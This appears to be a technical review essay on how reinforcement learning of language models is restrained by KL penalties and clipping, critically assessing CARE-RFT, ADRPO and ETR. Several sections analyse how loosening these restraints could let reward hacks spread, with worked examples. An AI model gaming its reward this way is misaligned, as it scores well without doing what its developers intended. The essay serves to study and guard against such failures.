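# Should training constraints be loosened where a language model is most confident?

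## How reward training is restrained, and what counts as confidence

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Scores rarely match exactly what the developers want, and the model can lose existing skills during this stage, so many training recipes include a restraint that keeps the model near its starting point.

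In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose relaxing that restraint on behaviour that the model has become confident in and that regularly earns reward. The argument is that a uniform restraint also holds back new, useful reasoning. In their runs on a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark reached 0.61 without the usual penalty and 0.51 with it. The worry is that confidence and regular reward are also signs of a reward hack, meaning behaviour that scores well without doing what the designers intended. Loosening the restraint based on those two signs would release the hack as readily as the good reasoning.

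Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, because they treat it as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. The *reference model* is a frozen copy of the starting model. The *proxy reward* is the score that training uses, which may differ from what the designers wanted to reward.

### Learned and verifiable rewards

A proxy reward can be learned or verifiable. A learned reward comes from a second neural network, which developers train on pairs of answers to predict which one was judged better. A verifiable reward comes from checking an answer with an answer key, a test suite or a similar rule.

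The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used both rule-based rewards and neural reward models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For mathematics, code and logic, it scored only the format and the correctness of the final answer, because it had observed that neural reward models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training. For general requests, it trained neural reward models, including one for helpfulness that was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. It used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage, since longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

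Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, describes verifiable rewards as "much less prone to overoptimization", where the score keeps rising while true quality falls. The comparison seems right, but the checkers that assign these rewards also make errors. If only the final answer is checked, a wrong derivation that reaches the right result by luck gets full marks, and a test suite covers only the cases its writer thought of.

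### One training step

DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and many later recipes for reasoning models modify it. For each question the algorithm samples a group of answers from the current policy, scores them, and compares each score with the rest of the group. The result is the *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

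Suppose the group has eight answers to a mathematics question, worth 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO gives every token in an answer that answer's advantage, then changes the model's weights to make tokens with positive advantage more probable and tokens with negative advantage less probable. It cannot identify which line of a right answer made it right.

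A right answer's advantage shrinks as the policy improves. A single right answer among eight gets an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group of that size. With six right, each gets only 0.58. When all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect on the policy. To avoid wasting computation on such groups, *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards questions on which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and samples others until the batch is full.

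In plain GRPO, the push towards a behaviour fades as that behaviour becomes regularly rewarded, but a penalty for drifting from the reference does not. When the policy answers a question correctly every time, only the penalty still acts on the policy for that question, pulling it back towards the reference until some answers in the group start to fail again.

### Clipping and the reverse KL penalty

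Reward training is commonly restrained in two ways. The first, clipping, limits a single step. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for reinforcement learning in general. The algorithm divides the policy's new probability for a token by its probability when the answer was sampled. With a clipping range of 0.2, raising the probability of a token with positive advantage stops improving the training objective once this ratio passes 1.2, and lowering the probability of a token with negative advantage stops improving it once the ratio falls below 0.8. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 for training with no restraint.

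Clipping already restricts increases more for rare tokens than for confident ones. *DAPO* points out that with a clipping range of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one step, while a token at 0.9 is in effect free to rise because its limit is 1.08, above any possible probability. *DAPO* therefore raises the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability from 1.2 to 1.28, to give rare tokens more room. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces this ratio with a measure of the difference between the old and new policies. In the simplest version, a rise from 0.01 to 0.11 and a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 count equally against the limit.

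Clipping limits the change in each step but not the total change, because each step starts from where the last one ended. A token with probability 0.01 that gains the full 20 per cent each time passes 0.5 after 22 steps.

The reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty limits how far the policy, the model being trained, drifts in total from the reference model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty on each token the policy produces is β × log r, where r is the policy's probability for that token divided by the reference model's, and β is a weight that the developers choose. If a token's probability has risen from 0.001 in the reference model to 0.3 in the policy, r is 300 and log r is 5.70. If the probability is 0.9 in both models, r is 1 and the penalty is zero.

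"Reverse" means that the average covers tokens sampled from the policy. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this form therefore imposes a large penalty where the policy puts substantial probability on text that is unlikely under the reference. The penalty is much smaller when the policy abandons text the reference would often have produced, because that text then rarely appears in the samples being averaged.

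If training ran to its optimum under this penalty, each answer's probability would equal its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. When one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 7.4 if β is 0.5, and by about 22,000 if β is 0.1. A small β therefore permits very large changes, but an answer with zero reference probability stays at zero.

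GRPO as DeepSeek wrote it computes the penalty differently, using 1/r + log r − 1 for each sampled token. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, found that this version omits a weight needed when the answers come from a slightly older policy. Without the weight, the gradient pulls a token down by β × (1 − 1/r), which never exceeds β however far the token has risen. With the weight restored, the pull grows with log r. The pull is therefore unbounded in the textbook form of the penalty, but some working implementations already have a ceiling.

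How much restraint developers apply has changed quickly. DeepSeek set the penalty's weight, β, at 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. In *DeepSeek-R1* it used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. The *DAPO* developers dropped the penalty, arguing that a policy learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. According to Lambert, the 2026 recipes for the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 models have no such penalty either. The team behind a third recipe, TMax, found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered reward, and chose not to use one. The developers of *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removed the penalty because two copies of the model did not fit in their GPU memory.

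Some evidence from a smaller setting favours keeping a KL penalty. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO runs that started from scratch with rare rewards collapsed without a KL term, and error rose as training went on. Because those runs had no separate reference model, the term tied the policy to a recent snapshot of itself. The result therefore supports using KL to stabilise training more than using it to keep a policy near its starting point. Still, a penalty that relaxes only on confident behaviour restrains training more than recipes with no penalty do.

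### Loosening a restraint is the opposite of lowering the pressure

"Easing off where the model is confident" could mean weakening the penalty or weakening the reward, which have opposite effects. Suppose the token whose probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.3 occurs in a right answer with an advantage of 1.73. With the textbook penalty and β at 0.04, the reward pushes the probability up with a force of 1.73 and the penalty pulls it down with 0.23, for a net push of 1.50. Removing the penalty raises the net push to 1.73, while halving the advantage and keeping the penalty cuts it to 0.64.

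The proposal at issue is to loosen the restraint, as removing the penalty does, which gives the proxy reward more influence over the token. Halving the advantage relaxes the optimization pressure instead, so the proxy reward has less influence. A developer who trusts the reward on confident behaviour would want it to have more influence there, while one who suspects that reward errors are concentrated in confident behaviour would want it to have less.

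### Four things called confidence

Papers in this area use "confidence" for at least four quantities, and a restraint can depend on one of them while the argument for it is about another.

The most direct measure of confidence is the probability that the current policy gives a token. A related measure is *entropy*, which describes the whole set of next-token probabilities. It is low when one token has most of the probability and high when the probability is spread over many. With only two options, a split of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33, and an even split has an entropy of 0.69. *DAPO* reports that entropy fell quickly in early runs, until the sampled answers to some questions were nearly identical.

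Another quantity is the rise in a token's probability since training began, which r measures. A high r doesn't always go with a high present probability. A token at 0.9 in both models is a confident choice in the ordinary sense, yet its r is 1 because training hasn't changed its probability. A token that has gone from 0.001 to 0.3 has an r of 300, although the policy still picks something else 70% of the time. A rule that loosens the constraint at high probability would act on the first token, where the reverse KL penalty is zero anyway, while a rule that loosens it at high r would act on the second, about which the policy is far from sure. The skewed penalty in *CARE-RFT* responds to r.

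Agreement among sampled answers measures confidence in whole answers. Researchers put the same question to the model several times and count how often the most common answer appears. Ten solutions may differ in nearly every sentence and still end in the same number, so agreement can be complete even when many of the chosen tokens were only slightly more probable than the alternatives. *CALIBER* (2026) makes the general point that token probabilities are estimates about tokens and do not measure whether an answer is correct. Counting exact matches fails for free-text answers, so semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning, as *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes. Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, but the restraints discussed here use probabilities and rewards.

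The reliability of the reward signal is the chance that a high score reflects a good answer. It is a property of the grader, not the model, and cannot be determined from the group of eight samples alone. If a test suite lacks the one case that would expose a shortcut, all eight programs can take the shortcut and pass. The policy then assigns its tokens high probability, r is high, and the samples agree and all receive the same reward, but the scores are wrong.

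### Calibration

Whether a model's confidence deserves trust is a question of *calibration*. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of all answers:

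ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) calculates the calibration error for nine predictions sorted by confidence into five bins. The top bin holds three predictions, with confidences of 0.83, 0.85 and 0.92, and two of them are right. Its accuracy is 0.67 and its average confidence is 0.87, a gap of 0.20, which is weighted by one third because the bin holds three of the nine predictions. Adding the smaller weighted gaps from the other occupied bins gives a total error of 0.104. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

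For language models, the result depends on which measure of confidence goes into the formula. Li and colleagues sample ten answers per question and use the share that agree with the majority. Their calibration results are therefore about agreement between answers, while their penalty acts on r, token by token. A low expected calibration error (ECE) after training would not show that r was a good guide to which behaviour should be constrained less.

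A low ECE also doesn't show that a model is accurate. If seven of ten pictures show cats, a classifier that answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of zero, as Pavlovic points out. Calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one confidence estimate that pooled repeated answers had an ECE of 17.62 per cent on questions like those in the training data and 30.53 per cent on unfamiliar ones, before the paper's proposed correction.

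The larger difficulty in detecting reward hacks is that expected calibration error (ECE) averages over all answers. Changing 20 out of 1,000 answers from confidently right to confidently wrong can move the ECE by at most 0.02. A model could therefore exploit a reward error with full confidence on one narrow kind of task and still look well calibrated overall. To find such an error, researchers have to check the confident, highly rewarded answers separately, using something other than the proxy reward.

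## A penalty that stops growing once the model is confident

CARE-RFT, short for Confidence-Anchored Regularized Reinforcement Finetuning, changes only the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Li and colleagues designed it to avoid a trade-off between mathematical ability and calibration. In their experiments, training without a penalty made the model better at mathematics but worse at judging what it knew. The usual reverse KL penalty protected the model's calibration but removed about half of the gain in mathematics.

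### Where the damage comes from

To find out how reward training harms calibration, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model from Alibaba, using GRPO on right answers only, on wrong answers only, and on both, each time with and without a reverse KL penalty. They measured mathematics on the MATH benchmark, and both factual accuracy and ECE on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Before training, the model scored 0.41 on MATH and 0.489 on TruthfulQA, with an ECE of 0.102.

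| Answers used | Penalty | MATH | TruthfulQA | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right only | none | 0.50 | 0.379 | 0.190 |
| Right only | reverse KL | 0.45 | 0.470 | 0.142 |
| Wrong only | none | 0.29 | 0.310 | 0.242 |
| Wrong only | reverse KL | 0.40 | 0.420 | 0.171 |
| Both | none | 0.61 | 0.350 | 0.210 |
| Both | reverse KL | 0.51 | 0.480 | 0.125 |

They explain that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so training on right answers also reinforces any faulty steps that came before a correct result, and the model becomes overconfident. Training on wrong answers lowers the probability of every token in them, including the many sound ones. The model then loses knowledge it had and has low confidence even when it is right. Training on wrong answers did more harm, and without a penalty it pushed the MATH score below its starting point.

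In *AGPO* (2026), however, a recipe dominated by wrong answers worked best with no penalty, scoring 77.2 per cent on MATH compared with 76.3 per cent at a β of 0.001. Performance did decline noticeably when training went on for hundreds of steps, and the CARE-RFT runs lasted 700, so the two results may be compatible. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) attributes miscalibration to a different part of GRPO, the division by the standard deviation in the advantage calculation. On a synthetic task where the model had to predict probabilities, removing the division reduced GRPO's final ECE from 0.239 to 0.002 with no loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that a penalty reduces miscalibration, but they did not try removing the division, so it is unclear how much this simpler fix would have achieved.

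### Comparing the policy with a mixture

The reverse KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model. CARE-RFT uses the *skew reverse KL*, which compares the policy with a mixture of the two:

mixture = α × policy + (1 − α) × reference

cost = sum over possible tokens of policy × log(policy / mixture)

When α is 0, the penalty is the ordinary reverse KL. Li and colleagues set α to 0.8, so they compare the policy with a mixture that is four fifths the policy itself.

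Skewing began as a remedy for missing data. *Measures of Distributional Similarity* (Lee, 1999) compared nouns by the verbs they occur with in newswire text. Ordinary KL divergence is undefined if the first noun occurs with a verb that never appears with the second. Mixing a little of the first noun's distribution into the second's removes the zero probability, and the version Lee tested mixed in 1 per cent. *On the Effectiveness of the Skew Divergence for Statistical Language Analysis* (Lee, 2001) found that the skewed measure beat ordinary KL even when ordinary KL was computed from more sophisticated probability estimates.

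*DistiLLM* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applied skewing to distillation, in which a small language model learns to imitate a larger one. The paper gave the gradient formula that CARE-RFT uses, and its experiments supported an α of 0.1. It also noted that the gradient shrinks as α grows, and that modern optimizers compensate by rescaling. That holds in distillation because the divergence is the only term being optimized. In reward training, the optimizer rescales the reward and the penalty together, so a penalty with a smaller gradient stays weak relative to the reward.

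### How low the ceiling is

The gradient coefficient, C, measures how hard the penalty pushes a token's probability down. It depends on r, the token's probability ratio to the reference:

C(r) = log(r / (αr + 1 − α)) + 1 − αr / (αr + 1 − α)

As r grows, r / (αr + 1 − α) approaches 1/α, so its logarithm approaches log(1/α). The other two terms approach 1 and −1, which cancel. The slope of C is (1 − α)² / (r(αr + 1 − α)²), which is always positive, so C rises towards log(1/α) but never exceeds it. With α at 0.8, C is 0.200 when r is 1 and 0.216 when r is 2, and its ceiling is 0.223.

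Most of that 0.223 has no effect. Probabilities must add up to one, so an equal push on every token changes nothing, and only differences between tokens matter. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) shows that the additive constant cancels across the vocabulary in the gradient. C is 0.200 for a token whose probability training has not changed, so the extra pull on a token whose probability has risen is C(r) − 0.200, which never exceeds 0.023. Under the ordinary reverse KL penalty, the extra pull is log r, which has no limit.

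| r | Extra pull, reverse KL | Extra pull, CARE-RFT (α = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.27 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.52 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.023 |
| 300 | 5.70 | 0.023 |

Negative numbers mean the penalty pushes the token's probability back up. For the token that rose from 0.001 to 0.3, the reward pushes the probability up with a force of 1.73. With β at 0.04, the ordinary penalty pulls it down with a force of 0.23, and CARE-RFT's penalty pulls it down with a force of less than 0.001.

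Li and colleagues describe their penalty as bounded for confident, consistently rewarded behaviour and "unbounded elsewhere". That is true of the gradient coefficient, which falls without limit as r approaches zero, but the penalty itself is bounded everywhere. The mixture's probability is always at least α times the policy's, so the ratio inside the logarithm cannot exceed 1/α. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that the skewed divergence is at most log(1/α), and also at most (1 − α) times the ordinary KL. With α at 0.8, a policy that had no overlap with the reference would have a divergence of 0.223 nats (units of the natural logarithm) per token. Multiplying by a β of 0.04 gives a penalty of 0.009 per token.

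Under the CARE-RFT paper's own condition for the best policy, the ceiling can let r explode, though the paper argues in an appendix that the ceiling works as a "soft clipping" that prevents this. At the optimum, the difference in C between a better token and a worse one equals the difference in their value divided by β. Since C for the better token can hardly rise, the worse token has to lose nearly all its probability to make up the difference. Suppose the reference gives two tokens probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and the rare one is worth 0.1 more. With β at 0.04, the best policy raises the rare token's probability to 0.012 under reverse KL and to 0.992 under CARE-RFT's penalty.

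Without a reward, both penalties would bring the policy back to the same place. *SelecTKD* (2025) shows that skewed divergences reach their minimum where the two models agree, for any α below 1. The choice of α affects how small a reward is enough to move the policy away from that point.

### Neither reward nor present confidence appears in the formula

The "confidence" in CARE-RFT's name refers to r, not to a token's current probability. A token whose probability has risen from 0.0001 to 0.01 gets nearly the full relaxation, even though the policy picks it only 1% of the time.

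A high r suggests that a token has been rewarded, but doesn't show it directly. Training mostly raises a token's probability because answers containing it scored well, but *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) found many exceptions when it tracked the equivalent ratio for whole answers during GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. As training went on, a substantial fraction of the answers that the answer key marked wrong became much more probable than they had been under the reference model, so even an accurate reward had not kept them from rising.

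The ordinary penalty does not distinguish good changes from bad ones either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical study of checkers that make mistakes, points out that a KL penalty depends on the policy and the reference, not on which answers are correct. It therefore limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction. If a bad behaviour is rare in the reference, a tight enough limit keeps it rare. CARE-RFT removes much of that limit without adding any information about correctness.

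### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on the MATH training problems for 700 steps. An answer earned 1 if its final result matched the answer key and −1 otherwise. They tested GRPO, DAPO, and GSPO, the last of which clips whole answers instead of single tokens. Both penalties had a β of 0.04. The MATH scores count a problem as solved if any of four attempts is right. The ECE figures again come from agreement among ten sampled answers to each TruthfulQA question.

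| Model and algorithm | MATH: none | MATH: reverse KL | MATH: CARE-RFT | ECE: none | ECE: reverse KL | ECE: CARE-RFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 0.610 | 0.510 | 0.600 | 0.210 | 0.125 | 0.132 |
| 3B, DAPO | 0.660 | 0.570 | 0.642 | 0.240 | 0.129 | 0.134 |
| 3B, GSPO | 0.701 | 0.590 | 0.693 | 0.260 | 0.131 | 0.139 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.724 | 0.602 | 0.699 | 0.145 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| 7B, DAPO | 0.761 | 0.641 | 0.740 | 0.151 | 0.090 | 0.099 |
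| 7B, GSPO | 0.798 | 0.673 | 0.776 | 0.149 | 0.088 | 0.101 |

In all six comparisons, CARE-RFT recovered at least 79 per cent of the MATH score lost under reverse KL. Its ECE was at most 0.013 above reverse KL's, and for GRPO on the larger model it was lower. Its factual accuracy was also close to reverse KL's. With GRPO on the 3B model, TruthfulQA accuracy was 0.350 without a penalty, 0.480 with reverse KL and 0.465 with CARE-RFT. On SelfAware, which tests whether a model admits not knowing the answer to an unanswerable question, the scores were 0.249, 0.351 and 0.355 respectively.

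Li and colleagues also varied α, using GRPO on the 3B model. Raising α from 0 to 0.4 and then 0.8 increased the MATH score from 0.510 to 0.562 and 0.600, while ECE rose from 0.125 to 0.128 and 0.132. At 0.9, the MATH score fell to 0.592 and ECE rose to 0.138. They take this as a sign that the method is starting to resemble training with no penalty. The resemblance is odd, though, because ECE is still far below the 0.210 of the run without a penalty, even though the extra pull on a boosted token cannot exceed 0.005 at an α of 0.9.

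The tables give one figure per setting and no spread across repeated runs. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the sampling error on each accuracy score is about 0.017. The decline from 0.480 to 0.458 as α rises could therefore be mostly noise, but the drop to 0.350 without a penalty is much too large to be noise.

### Why calibration survives such a weak penalty

If CARE-RFT's penalty does little to hold down a token whose probability is rising, something else must be protecting calibration, most likely the penalty's effect on other tokens. Whenever one token gains probability, others lose it, and the penalty pushes those back up.

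Suppose the reference gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and training has moved them to 0.95 and 0.05, so their values of r are 1.9 and 0.1. CARE-RFT pulls the pair back towards an even split with a force of 0.53, before weighting by β. The token that lost probability accounts for 0.52 of this, and the one that gained for only 0.02. Ordinary reverse KL would pull with a force of 2.94, so the skewed version is much weaker here too, but the losing token keeps its pull from nearly vanishing. The pull also gets stronger as the losing token's probability approaches zero.

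The entropy measurements fit this account. Without a penalty, average token entropy fell almost to zero during training. With reverse KL it levelled off at a high value, and with CARE-RFT it settled in between. A high ECE on TruthfulQA mostly reflects a model giving the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, which is less likely when the policy keeps some probability on the alternatives.

The training problems contained no TruthfulQA questions, so the ECE results measure how much training on mathematics harmed the model's calibration on unrelated facts. CARE-RFT limits this harm well. The reported ECE does not measure the model's calibration on the mathematics it learned to solve confidently, where the penalty relaxes most.

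### Would a smaller ordinary penalty do the same?

The experiments use the same β for both penalties, but the penalties are not equally strong. Near the reference, where r is close to 1, the slope of C is (1 − α)², or 0.04 when α is 0.8, while the slope for reverse KL is 1. So for small changes, CARE-RFT with a β of 0.04 acts like an ordinary reverse KL penalty with a β of 0.0016. Li and colleagues did not test other values of β, so some of the gain may come from a weaker penalty overall rather than from its new shape.

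Other experiments give good reason to suspect this. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with reverse KL weights (β) from 0.05 to 1, and the lower weights gave higher accuracy. In *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a β of 0.001 beat 0.04 on three of four tasks, scoring 56.3 per cent against 53.9 on image classification. *Where to Look* (2026) reports an exception, in a model trained to move to a target viewpoint. Its success rate was 24.8 per cent before reward training, and fell to 15.0 at a β of 0.05 and 9.4 at 0.01. The model also became worse at stopping at the right time. A reverse KL run with a β of about 0.0016, scored on both MATH and ECE, would be the natural control for CARE-RFT.

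The baseline raises a second doubt. Li and colleagues describe the reverse KL penalty by its textbook formula, which puts no limit on the pull on rising tokens, and ran it in VeRL, a widely used training library. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), nearly every GRPO implementation uses the version with a biased gradient, which already limits the pull on a rising token to β. If the baseline runs used that version, CARE-RFT lowered an existing limit from 1 to 0.023 (both before weighting by β). The baseline may also have been weaker than it needed to be. Shah and colleagues found that, for Qwen2.5-7B at a β of 0.05, the unbiased version beat the common one by an average of 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on science questions outside the training domain.

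A programmer reimplementing CARE-RFT could introduce a related error by adding the sampled log-ratio to the training loss and letting the software differentiate it. Shah and colleagues show that with the ordinary log-ratio this has no effect on average, because it omits the part of the gradient that comes from sampling. With the skewed ratio, it would drive the policy further from the reference, because it leaves a downward push of (1 − α)/(αr + 1 − α) on each sampled token. At an α of 0.8, that push is 0.71 for a token that has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability and almost zero for one that has risen a hundredfold. The gradient in the CARE-RFT paper includes the missing part, so the method as written does not have this fault.

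### Related penalties

No independent group appears to have published a replication of CARE-RFT. The skewed divergence is still used for distillation. For example, *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (2026) uses it because it is more stable when the teacher and student are continuing different pieces of text.

Other reward-training methods use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average and also has a ceiling. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) divides the training questions into a set for exploring, where the policy has as much freedom as possible, and a set for retaining old abilities. Only the second set gets a penalty, which is either Jensen–Shannon or forward KL, which penalizes the policy for abandoning outputs the reference would often produce. The developer decides where to loosen the constraint by choosing questions, without using r.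 *DyJR* (2026) applies a Jensen–Shannon term to stored successful answers to keep the policy's solutions diverse. It also warns that the gradient can still be unbounded when the divergence has a ceiling, which applies to CARE-RFT too.

*Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) also caps its signal on one side only, but it chooses the side by the kind of behaviour. It caps the signal on tokens associated with deliberation and lets the penalty on tokens associated with shortcuts keep growing, on the grounds that the most extreme shortcuts should be suppressed most. CARE-RFT instead caps the pull on every token whose probability has risen, including shortcuts.

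### Compared with no penalty at all

A defender of CARE-RFT can fairly object to the word "loosening", because many current recipes, including *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), have no penalty to loosen. For a developer using one of these recipes, CARE-RFT adds a constraint. With GRPO on the 3B model, it cut ECE from 0.210 to 0.132 and lowered the MATH score by only 0.01.

The objection holds for forgetting, because the added restraint works mainly by preserving some probability for the alternatives that training displaces. It is much weaker for new behaviour that the reward has raised from almost zero probability. CARE-RFT's direct pull on such behaviour is below 0.001 at a β of 0.04, so a developer who adopts it gains little there over having no penalty.

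How much that matters depends on how often the reward is wrong, which the experiments were not designed to measure. Li and colleagues rewarded solutions whose final answer matched a key, on problems with one correct result. They did not test a faulty checker or a learned reward model, and they trained no model larger than 7 billion parameters or from outside the Qwen2.5 family. They also did not report how many of the rewarded solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, although they identify such solutions as a cause of overconfidence.

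## Restraints that loosen as the reward signal gets stronger

CARE-RFT's penalty depends on how far a token's probability has risen, and its formula does not include the reward. Other designs loosen the restraint according to the advantage, which measures an answer's reward relative to the other answers to the same question, so they give extra freedom to different behaviour and at different times.

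### Two rules based on the advantage

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, let the penalty weight vary from answer to answer. Their method, ADRPO, uses this rule, where A is the answer's advantage and β₀ is the weight for an average answer:

penalty weight = β₀ − A

The penalty is weaker for an answer that beats its group and stronger for one that does worse. Fan and colleagues argue that any fixed weight is a bad compromise, because a high weight limits how much the model can gain from good answers and a low one risks collapse and reward hacking. Wrong answers did damage in the CARE-RFT experiments, which supports the stronger penalty on poor answers.

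Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, change the clipping range, the limit on a single step, instead of the penalty. In their method, Elastic Trust Regions, the range with the published settings is:

clipping range = 0.2 + 0.1 × tanh(A) + 0.1 × 4p(1 − p)

The tanh function maps the advantage to a value between −1 and 1, and p is the share of the group's answers that are right. The last term is largest when half the answers are right, because evenly split groups carry the most information, and it is zero when all or none are right.

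Zhang and colleagues start their derivation from a fixed KL penalty, under which the best step is already proportional to the advantage. A fixed clipping limit cuts the largest of these steps short, and ETR restores some of their lost size. In ADRPO, a high advantage both strengthens the reward's effect on the update and weakens the penalty opposing it.

### What happens in a group of eight

The table applies both rules to a group of eight answers, each scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, with β₀ set to 0.04. "Capped" means the advantage used in ADRPO's weight is kept within ±0.04, as in Fan and colleagues' text and audio runs.

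| Right answers | Advantage if right | ADRPO weight if right, uncapped | ADRPO weight if right, capped | ETR range if right | ETR range if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −2.61 | 0 | 0.343 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −1.69 | 0 | 0.369 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 1.29 | −1.25 | 0 | 0.380 | 0.229 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.96 | 0 | 0.376 | 0.224 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −0.54 | 0 | 0.327 | 0.181 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −0.34 | 0 | 0.280 | 0.145 |
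| 8 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.200 | none wrong |

Without a cap, ADRPO's weight is negative for every right answer in a mixed group, so the training objective rewards the policy for moving away from the reference. For a token that has risen from 0.001 to 0.125 in the only right answer of eight, the reward pushes the probability up with a force of 2.65, and the textbook penalty, now reversed, adds another 12.6. Clipping does not limit this push, because it applies only to the reward term. A negative weight also pushes down any token in the right answer that had become less likely than in the reference, even though the reward pushes it up. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the rule more generally, as any function that lowers the penalty for high-advantage samples. A function that stayed above zero would avoid the problem without a cap.

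With the cap, ADRPO switches the penalty weight between fixed values instead of varying it gradually. In a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, every advantage is at least 0.38 in magnitude, far above 0.04, so each right answer gets a weight of 0 and each wrong one gets 0.08, no matter how few are right. The weight returns to 0.04 only when all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong.

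ETR's range for a right answer varies with how rare right answers are, and it peaks at three successes in eight. Up to that point, the growing bonus for a more evenly split group outweighs the falling advantage. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, the limit on wrong answers tightens only when at least six of the eight answers are right. With fewer successes, the same bonus raises that limit above 0.2, although they describe the method as tightening it.

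### New hacks and established ones

Suppose a reward hack depends on one token with two options. The reference gives the hack a probability of 0.001, and the policy's probability matches the hack's share of the group. The next table gives the total pull back towards the reference when β is 0.04. This total includes both the pressure on the hack and the support for the displaced alternative.

| Answers using the hack | Ordinary reverse KL | CARE-RFT | ADRPO, capped | ETR clipping range |
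|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.343 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.28 | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.376 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.35 | 0.017 | 0.17 | 0.280 |

Capped ADRPO removes about 95 per cent of the ordinary pull while the hack is still unusual, but only about half when seven of the eight answers use it, because the doubled penalty on the remaining honest answer helps preserve that alternative. When all eight use the hack, the penalty on it returns to full weight. CARE-RFT removes nearly all the pull throughout, and the amount removed grows from 0.20 to 0.34 as the hack spreads.

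When the policy first produces the hack, r is still 1 and there is no penalty, so only the clipping range matters. With a range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 needs 22 full steps to pass 0.5. With a range of 0.343, it needs 14. So ETR would speed up a newly discovered hack much more than an established one. Like any clipping rule, it affects how fast a hack spreads but doesn't limit how common it can become.

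Loosening the restraint on a rare success is valuable when the grader is sound, because that success may be the only evidence the policy gets about how to solve a hard problem. But the advantage measures only how unusual a score is, and more unusual scores can be less trustworthy. Suppose a checker passes 2 per cent of wrong answers. On a question that the policy solves 80 per cent of the time, about one pass in 200 is false. On a question it solves 1 per cent of the time, about two passes in three are false. Zhang and colleagues call high-advantage answers "high-confidence paths", yet with this checker the rarest successes are the least reliable. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* points out that two answers in a group can also receive equal rewards without being equally correct.

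### What ETR gained

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems with an answer key, sampling eight answers per problem. They compared ETR with ordinary GRPO and with GRPO using a fixed, wider range of 0.28. The scores below are average accuracy over 32 attempts per problem, across four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO, 0.2 | GRPO, 0.28 | ETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
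| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.187 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.515 |
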